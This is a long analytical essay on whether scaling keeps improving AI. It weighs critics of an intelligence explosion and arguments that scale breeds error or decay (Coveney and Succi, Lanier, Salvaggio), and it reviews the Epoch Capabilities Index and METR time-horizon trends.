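Physical limits are the most certain obstacle to continued progress. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more densely takes more electricity than a circuit can carry without overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Better software can get around some of this, because developers can run it on chips they already have, but each round of improvement still takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that super-exponential progress would probably end once developers could not shorten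 the rounds any further. Growth therefore cannot be infinite, but there is no physical reason to expect it to stop near the human level, since the brain itself runs on very little power.

### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he doubts that anyone can say what that would mean. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought at best linear improvements in performance. He thinks the scaling laws for language models don't support the case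 for an intelligence explosion either, because these power laws also give less than proportional returns.

Computer chess ratings climbed in almost a straight line for over thirty years, while computing capacity and algorithms improved exponentially. In a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten considered what would happen to self-improving AI if designing machines is like playing chess. The rate at which AI improves would then be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, and after a time T its intelligence would have grown roughly as T × log T. It would be about 13 times as high after 10,000 units of time as after 1,000, compared with 10 times under strictly linear growth.

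The table compares this with other assumptions. Intelligence, I, starts at 1, and in every row it begins by growing at a rate of 1 unit a year. (The logarithmic row adds 1 to the logarithm, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and growth would never start.)

| Rate of improvement | Kind of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| I² | Hyperbolic, infinite after 1 year | Just under 1 year |
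| I | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| 1 + ln I | Slightly faster than linear | About 149 years |
| 1 | Linear | 999 years |

All four systems start out improving at the same speed, so early progress cannot show which row we are in.

Bostrom's model belongs in the first row. He defines the rate of improvement as the design effort applied to AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If a system's effort rises with its own intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. For hyperbolic growth, recalcitrance must fall as intelligence rises. Bostrom argues that it does by supposing that AI systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad replies that the doublings were in hardware, which is not the same as intelligence, and that the effort was far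 from constant. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, the model belongs in the last row.

Chalmers's argument belongs in the second row. It depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that design ability increases in proportion to intelligence. Thorstad objects that the example of Turing is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He also objects that the example doesn't concern intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

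The weak point in Felten's and Thorstad's evidence is the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again, so a 1,000-point lead gives odds of about 316 to 1. The straight line in the ratings therefore represents exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a measure that shows sustained exponential gains. One candidate now is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, which is covered with the benchmark trends.

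An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better AI system can do AI research, which chess ratings don't measure. Felten accepted that nobody knows whether machine design resembles chess, but he found it "very plausible" and put the burden of proof on singularity theorists. If he is right, the weak version fails along with the strong one, because research would hardly speed up as the researchers improved. Superintelligence would still be possible, since T × log T eventually passes any level, but it might take a very long time.

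### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder, an effect he called the complexity brake. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, quotes a summary of Allen's view in his 2025 essay *State of play of AI progress*. The evidence it gives is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since.

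A fall in patents per person isn't strong evidence, because the total number of inventions can still rise, and a count of patents gives a trivial one the same weight as an important one. Allen's brake applies to the understanding of intelligence, but if Sutton's history of the field is right, AI has advanced largely by using compute in place of understanding. The brake would matter more if developers ran out of ways to make that substitution, but even then it would delay superintelligence without ruling it out.

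Lambert's own argument, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), is closer to how companies actually build models. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires models to keep producing better models without outside help, each generation to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency as it runs. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but he also expects friction to undermine all three conditions. The more agents and compute a company puts on a problem, the more of the work gets lost or repeated. He thinks that in retrospect progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

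The friction Lambert describes in most detail is that agents are good at improving one number. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for example, lets agents run experiments on their own to lower a model's loss. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful, and the best human researchers are instead good at getting many improvements to work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the training that follows pretraining is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. This work can be unpredictable. In the earlier essay, he says that when his team trained Tülu 3, a small set of machine-written examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls that a lucky find and doubts that an agent steadily optimizing for a target would have made it.

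He argues from experience and doesn't measure how fast the friction grows, so it is hard to tell from his essays whether it would slow progress by 10% or by 90%. Some of his forecasts also look less plausible now. In 2025 he predicted that no AI system would be intelligent enough to transform the nature of a field, and results such as the 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations make that look doubtful for mathematics. But these results fit his explanation that AI surpasses people most in closed worlds with simple ways to check an answer, and much of AI research doesn't meet those conditions.

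Lambert also suggested that a falling share of compute for research would be a sign that no explosion is coming. If more research compute reliably brought very rapid progress, companies would give research priority over serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025 still put research ahead of inference, but they cover only one company and one year, too little to show a trend.

Lambert denies that there will be an explosion, but he disputes little else. In March 2026 he expected at least another year of rapid progress at the leading companies and "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

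### A missing ingredient

Other critics think today's language models lack something that no amount of scaling will supply. One candidate is the ability to learn from little experience. A teenager in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. The gap is still very large after allowing for the teenager's years of seeing and moving and a brain shaped by evolution. Another candidate is continual learning. Developers freeze a language model's parameters after training, so it does not keep learning from its work as an employee would. A third is a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets a system predict the effects of its actions.

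Several prominent researchers have left large laboratories to look for what they think scaling is missing, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reported in 2026.

| Researcher | Left | New company | What it is building | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Meta | AMI Labs | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
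| David Silver | Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence | Systems that learn from their own experience, without human data | Over $1 billion |
| Yuan Cao | Google DeepMind | Unreasonable Labs | Language models joined to explicit, rule-based reasoning | $13.5 million |

LeCun's approach builds on a design called JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, while JEPA first compresses what it observes into an abstract description and makes predictions about that description, so it can ignore details that don't matter. A robot running one version followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. Computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, also works on world models and raised $1 billion in 2026.

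Silver led the reinforcement learning research at DeepMind that produced AlphaZero, which beat the best chess programs without studying any human games. He is betting that this way of learning will carry over to protein folding, even though chess skill doesn't. Cao compares a language model to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has holes, and he thinks truly new ideas fall through them.

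The evidence that language models lack these things is mixed. Researchers trained a small GPT model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. In a later experiment, models learned to give almost flawless driving directions in New York City, but their internal map of the city included impossible routes. Cao's claim about new ideas is hard to test. His company's showpiece was a strong, flexible, lightweight sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, but when Transformer's journalists gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, they thought its answer looked similar.

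The alternatives are also far behind. Oliver Cameron, who runs the company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. World models will need far more data to improve as much as language models have since then, so they depend on scaling too.

These critics deny that scaling up language models will be enough, but they aren't predicting a permanent plateau. Silver is explicitly trying to build superintelligence. If they are right, progress will be delayed until somebody finds the missing ingredient, and the delay could be short. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50%. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) reports that some analysts also expect to need one or two breakthroughs, perhaps in long-term memory and continual learning. The big laboratories are also looking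 for the missing ingredient, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, to study new designs. Language models may themselves help with the search.

### Fast capabilities, slow effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how fast AI changes the world than on how capable it becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society. A new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers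 insist on caution.

Felten had made a similar observation about computing power. It grew by about 60% a year for decades, roughly a ten-billion-fold improvement, but its effects on society arrived gradually. People value computing only for what it brings them, such as better health, and turning computing power into those benefits is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Felten by doubting that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a useful idea. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can keep it by using AI tools. They therefore reject the popular idea of the singularity as a sudden upheaval, even if AI outperforms people on many tests.

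The argument that slow adoption will limit progress is strongest for hospitals, courts and factories and weakest for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for a regulator's approval or rebuilding a factory. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold back capability mainly if customers spent too little on AI to pay for the next round of training.

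## The case that more scale brings disorder or decay

Some critics expect that past a certain point, larger models, larger datasets and longer chains of automated work will produce more errors, which would be worse than a plateau. Their case is strongest for systems that build on their own output, because one mistake can cause the next. Suppose ten times the compute cuts the chance of a mistake at each step by a fifth, and people respond by giving the model jobs with ten times as many steps. The average job will then contain eight times as many mistakes, even though the model is better at every step.

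### The price of a tenfold cut in error

*The wall confronting large language models* (Coveney and Succi, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument. Coveney and Succi work on computer simulation, where researchers judge a method by how fast its error falls as they add computing power. If error is proportional to C^−a, where C is compute, reducing the error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much compute. The Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent a of one half, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as much compute, which scientists already consider a lot.

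For language models, Coveney and Succi use the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, which are 0.095 for data, 0.075 for parameters and 0.05 for compute. They round these up to 0.1 to be generous. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the reducible loss in the corrected Chinchilla law, with parameters and data growing together.

| What falls | Exponent | Resources to halve it | Resources to cut it tenfold |
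|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model loss, generous figure | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model loss, by compute | 0.05 | About a million times | 10^20 times |
| Reducible loss only | 0.178 | About 49 times | About 400,000 times |

The enormous figures in the middle rows come from treating the whole loss as error, including the part that no model can remove. Chinchilla's loss was 1.97, and even a perfect model's would be about 1.82, so no amount of compute could cut it tenfold. Coveney and Succi partly concede the point, calling loss a "pseudo-metric" and accepting that slightly mispredicting the next word is often harmless.

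In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) reply to critics who pointed to the floor, which the paper calls a pedestal. They argue that even if the part above the floor shrinks with an exponent of about one third, the floor soon dominates and the total falls as slowly as before. The arithmetic is correct, but it still treats the unpredictability of the text as the model's error. They make a better point when they explain why exponents are small, citing a theory in which the exponent is roughly 4/d, where d is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the data. They put d at around 100 for language models, which would make the exponent about 0.04.

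All these compute estimates also assume a fixed training method, so they leave out the contribution of better algorithms. Effective compute includes that contribution, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows tenfold a year. If that rate continued, even a 10^20-fold increase would take only twenty years, though growth may well not last that long.

Small exponents therefore mean that progress requires large increases in resources, but they do not make the error grow. Coveney and Succi reserve the word "wall" for the point where the exponent changes sign and added resources increase the error. They say that language models have not reached it.

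### How slow improvement could turn into decay

Coveney and Succi illustrate such a wall with a school calculation. To estimate the slope of a curve, a computer can divide the difference in height between two nearby points by the distance between them. Moving the points closer together improves the estimate at first. But computers store a fixed number of digits, so when the points are very close, rounding errors swamp the tiny difference in height and the estimate gets worse. In their example, the estimate starts to worsen at a spacing of about a thousandth with seven-digit arithmetic and about a millionth with sixteen digits. They suggest that rounding errors deserve attention in large AI systems too, since these perform far more operations.

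Coveney and Succi's main proposal is that a neural network's ability to learn also exposes it to serious errors. The network learns complicated patterns because its layers distort their inputs, so inputs that follow a bell curve come out with a different distribution. That distribution may have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Learning how often rare extremes occur takes many samples, so uncertainty shrinks slowly, which would explain the small exponents. A model that misjudges the extremes makes errors that lead to more errors, particularly if later models train on its output, as in the experiments on model collapse. They call the result degenerative AI.

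The paper is inconsistent about how likely this path is. The abstract calls it very probable but avoidable, while the conclusion mentions its "inevitability" and then says that nobody has to take it. To avoid it, the paper recommends relying more on scientific understanding of a problem and less on brute force.

The first step of this argument is weak. Small exponents are evidence of fat tails only if nothing else explains them, and in a 2026 paper Succi and colleagues offer another explanation, the number of dimensions in the data, which involves no build-up of errors. Coveney and Succi also acknowledge that a distribution can differ from a bell curve without having fat tails. Their worked example overstates the danger as well. For values that can reach 100 times the typical size, they conclude that a researcher would need 10,000 times as many samples as for a bell curve. They left out a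 fourth root, and by their own definitions the answer is about ten times as many.

There may be a remedy for accumulating hardware errors. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports that language models trained with the same hardware faults they will meet in use become more resistant to errors as they grow, while conventionally trained models do not.

### From loss to reliability

A model can have a high loss and still be reliable. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

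R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If a prompt narrows 16 equally likely outputs to two, it supplies three of the four bits needed to identify the right one, and the ceiling is 0.75. Arithmetic has a ceiling of 1, because the question determines the answer. The ceiling for a medical diagnosis may start lower and reach 1 once further tests supply the missing information. The ceiling for a poem never reaches 1, because readers disagree about what makes a poem good.

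The floor in the scaling law reflects this kind of ambiguity across all the training text, so a model could do arithmetic perfectly and still never be able to predict a novelist's next word. Majumdar compared benchmarks on which the leading models had nearly identical scores, a sign that progress there had stalled. The top scores on these benchmarks were nearly perfect in mathematics, but most were well below the maximum in writing.

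Long tasks are harder because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time. Developers can get the same improvement without improving the model by adding a checker that catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten. Majumdar shows mathematically that occasional correction by a perfect checker can limit accumulated error. Coveney and Succi also see promise in this approach, and suggest letting a language model propose ideas freely while other components evaluate them, as in AlphaEvolve, a system that generates variants of a program and keeps the best. But they doubt that agents built from language models will avoid the underlying costs.

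Tools work best when mistakes are predictable. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a study of 83 models on 35 datasets in which a few of 17 error categories accounted for most failures. Giving a model a Python interpreter, which runs code exactly, removes the calculation errors from several categories. The paper also argues that reliability falls less than proportionally as outputs get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on repetitive tasks, errors instead accumulated faster than in proportion to length. Accuracy dropped sharply at lengths of roughly 10 to 300, far below the amount of text the models could handle. How errors build up therefore seems to depend on the task, and a promising average could hide a sharp drop in accuracy.

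*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the most direct claim that scale harms reliability, and its abstract begins by calling bigger language models less reliable. The study measured how often models made unsupported factual claims at the start and end of long answers. In one test, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, started with 63% of its claims unsupported and ended with about 72%, a relative rise of 14%. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, went from 11% to about 28%, a relative rise of 153%. The large model deteriorated faster, but its claims were still more reliable at the end of an answer than the small model's were at the start.

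Chakrabarti also found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in an 8-billion-parameter one. But both chances fell in the larger model, from 74% to 29% after a supported claim and from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported one. A better reason for concern is that these follow-on errors are harder to catch. A common detection method, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, gave signals about 30% weaker for them than for the first error in a run.

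### Patterns that size alone creates

Coveney and Succi also argue that larger datasets contain more misleading patterns. They rely on Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), a response to a popular claim that with enough data, correlations could replace scientific theories.

Calude and Longo start from theorems showing that complete disorder is impossible. The string 01100110, for example, contains no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 to the end puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain such a pattern. Van der Waerden's theorem extends this to patterns of any chosen length and any number of symbols, provided the string is long enough. Ramsey's theorem guarantees similar regularities in relationships. Any group of six people, for example, includes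 at least three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. These patterns appear because of the size of the data, whatever the data describe.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. They show that most possible datasets are effectively random, meaning that no program much shorter than the dataset could produce it. Fewer than one in 10^30 strings of 1,000 binary digits can be shortened by even 10%, and the fraction shrinks exponentially as strings get longer. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

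Coveney and Succi take this to mean that spurious correlations will swamp true ones as training data grow. That does not follow, because the count covers all possible strings, and people do not write by picking strings at random. Ordinary text has real regularities, which is why compression programs can shrink it. The theorem guarantees that a large dataset contains some accidental patterns, but not that a model will learn them in preference to the real ones.

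New data also expose accidental patterns. If someone tests about a million arbitrary rules for predicting coin tosses against 20 tosses, one rule will probably get them all right, but its chance of predicting the next 20 is about one in a million. A model that relied on coincidences would likewise do well on its training text and badly on text it had not seen. Scaling laws instead show that loss on unseen text falls as data grow.

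Testing on new data does not reveal a pattern that is present in both the training and test data but absent elsewhere. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on one machine, a model might learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease, and still pass every test that uses the same hospital's scans. Coveney and Succi similarly say that testing on held-back parts of one dataset has limited value. Calude and Longo's theorem does not cover this kind of error, which comes from how people collected the data. Calude and Longo wanted scientists to combine learning from data with theory, and they noted many successful uses of such learning.

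### Worse software and stupid crowds

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued long before language models that more computing power could make systems worse. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software grows slower and more bloated as hardware improves. His example was a program that took about an hour to index the files on his laptop in 1990, but had to run overnight on a far more powerful laptop ten years later. In Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything?* he went further, saying that software often lost abilities it had started with.

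Lanier gave several causes. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Parts of a system grow at different rates, as when disks outgrew the connections used to read them, and the slowest part holds up the rest. Large programs also accumulate old code that nobody dares to change. Above all, he thought, software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". He imagined a future "planet of helpdesks" where almost everyone worked to keep computers running.

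Lanier admitted that he was being a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Both exceptions used statistical methods that learn from data, as language models do. A neural network has no line of code that must be exactly right, and scaling laws show that it improves with hardware, contrary to his rule. His argument applies better to the ordinary software around a model, such as the tools an agent uses, and to the growing body of code that AI writes. If machines write code faster than anyone can check or simplify it, software could become brittle again on a larger scale.

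Lanier later criticized the belief that pooling many people's contributions produces a higher intelligence. In *Digital Maoism* (2006), he complained that Wikipedia kept describing him as a film director, however often someone corrected it. He also described a site that combined other sites' news rankings and gave a student's ice-cream-eating record at least as much prominence as a serious earthquake in Java. Each layer of pooling had removed more of the context and judgment that individuals supplied. He warned that the "hive mind is too chaotic to be fed back into itself".

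Lanier accepted that crowds can be brilliant. When students guess the number of jellybeans in a jar, their average is usually very close to the true number. He thought a crowd was likely to be smart if it did not set its own questions, if its answers could be judged by a simple result such as a number, and if individuals controlled the quality of its information. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, replied that Wikipedia's strength came from organizing an enormous amount of labour and had nothing to do with averaging opinions.

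Language models learn from pooled human writing, so Lanier's objection seems to apply to them. But reinforcement learning on mathematics and code largely meets his conditions, because people choose the problems and an automatic check scores the answers. His argument therefore gives little reason to expect decay in those subjects, and more reason to expect it in writing, design and other work that depends on taste, and perhaps in groups of AI agents that set one another's tasks.

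### The microphone and the loudspeaker

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) applies a similar objection to AI that improves AI. Salvaggio argues that a closed system of self-improvement, with nothing to redirect it, would break down like audio feedback, in which a microphone picks up its own output from a loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. Improvement needs varied input and a signal that can stand in for human judgment. Such signals exist for code and mathematics, but Salvaggio doubts that success there will bring the other abilities that self-improvement requires.

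Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they did not use feedback well or start over when an approach had clearly failed.

Whether a loop breaks down depends on how many errors survive each pass. Suppose each generation of a model adds one new error per thousand facts and passes on some multiple, g, of the errors it inherited:

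errors in the next generation = g × errors now + 1

Starting from zero, the total levels off at two per thousand if checks remove half of the inherited errors (g = 0.5). If nothing removes them (g = 1), it reaches 20 per thousand after 20 generations. If inherited errors also cause new ones (g = 1.1), it reaches 57 by then and grows faster with each generation.

AlphaZero also learned in a closed loop, by playing against itself, but the rules of the game determined who won, so bad strategies lost. Salvaggio's comparison is most convincing where no such outside test exists. Salvaggio does not call the problem unsolvable.

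Greater scale may also weaken some harmful loops. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied agents built on small language models, which tended to repeat an action they had just seen fail. Within a model family, the larger version did this less. It copied less from its recent text but was no better at understanding the error message. A trend line through all the models suggested that the problem would vanish at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time shifted that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and the paper advises against relying on it.

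### Predictions to test

The arguments for disorder and decay predict results that researchers can look for:

- If scaling hits the wall that Coveney and Succi describe, larger models will start to do worse than smaller ones trained in the same way.
- If errors pile up faster than tools and checkers can remove them, the length of task that models complete reliably will stop growing or shrink.
- If fat-tailed errors come with the ability to learn, stronger models will make less consistent mistakes, as the "hot mess" hypothesis also predicts.
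- If accidental patterns overwhelm real ones, the gap between performance on training data and on new data will widen as datasets grow.
- If Lanier is right about software, the work of maintaining and correcting AI systems will grow faster than the useful work they do.
- If Lanier is right about crowds, models trained on pooled human work and groups of agents will do well mainly where people set the questions and a simple score settles the answers.
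- If Salvaggio is right, models that learn mostly from their own output will lose variety with each generation, and AI agents doing research will keep returning to the same ideas unless something outside the loop redirects them.

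## Does capability still rise with compute?

In late 2026 the best AI models were still improving on the broadest tests, about twice as fast as before the middle of 2024. Companies also used more compute every year. But they changed their training methods over the same period, so the trend alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the added compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

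A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can usually compare models for only a few years, because early models all score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers longer periods by linking 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. When several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is. Epoch AI can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test.

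Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, s, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates C, D and s for all models and benchmarks together, without using compute or release dates. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

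Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 was above that trend. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model needs to gain about 13 points to go from 20% to 80%. The same rise takes about 35 points on WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems.

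The index is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. A different formula could rank them in the same order but stretch or squeeze the top of the scale, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't show that capability is rising steadily. A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that when Epoch AI first scored the model, it got 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where it trailed an older Anthropic model.

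Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so each tenfold increase has lately come with a rise of about 14 points in the index. That ratio has not been constant. The index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, even as growth in new AI computing capacity slowed, which Bogaart and colleagues report fell from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. The capacity figures cover the whole industry and not any one model's training, but they suggest that progress sped up because developers changed how they used their compute.

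*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the same method to detect sudden accelerations. In a November 2026 note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist traced the acceleration to OpenAI first and then Anthropic. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, which looks more like a one-off gain from a new training method than continuing acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI's own help with research.

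### Time horizons

METR also measures ability by the length of tasks a model can complete, which is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A fitted curve shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, not that the model works for five hours.

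| Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week |

The first two figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the next two from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites reporting by The Information. METR changed its task set during this period, so the growth from row to row is approximate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimated a doubling time of 7 months for the older trend, or 3.3-fold growth a year, and 3.5 months for the trend since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. Faisal gives 3.6 months for METR's November 2026 update.

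Thorstad had challenged believers in the singularity to produce a measure of ability that shows sustained exponential gains, and time horizons are the best answer so far. But difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because some of the early growth was easier than it looked, the later growth, on tasks longer than half an hour, is better evidence of rising ability.

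The speed of the trend is also more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

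Measurement has become harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do most of METR's tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those take people. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the range that then separated the leading models, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. New tasks are expensive, since having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would use 3,200 hours of their time.

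A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Opus 4.6's at about an hour. Between those two models, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon about 2.4-fold. Given the width of the interval, the difference could be noise. If it is real, models' ability to attempt much longer tasks improved faster than their ability to complete them reliably.

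### Work that a program cannot check

Most of these tests use tasks with answers that a computer can check, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. METR's November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap at Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

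Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most sweeping case against the trends, comparing forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. Converting index scores into time horizons suggests that the best models of September 2026 should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work, and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on both sides. OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

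A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but its exact size means little because the 26.7 hours was converted from another scale and METR never measured it. Naam also discusses the objection that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were, no model could reach 80% at any task length. Even so, these data are good evidence that a model able to complete METR tasks that take a working week can't necessarily complete company work of the same length. They also make the slope of the trend less certain for ordinary work, because performance can improve quickly on a benchmark and slowly on tasks outside it.

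### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, before most of this growth, many people in the field thought scaling had stalled. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May to expect a significant improvement on the previous flagship. One OpenAI employee said Orion was better at language but might not be better at coding. The Information attributed the smaller gain to a shortage of good text and the side effects of training on machine-made data. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had done much to popularize scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had an interest in saying this, because he had since started a competing company with much less money.

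OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In July, it withdrew the model from its service for software developers because GPT-4.1, a smaller model it had since introduced, did about as well on many tasks at a much lower price.

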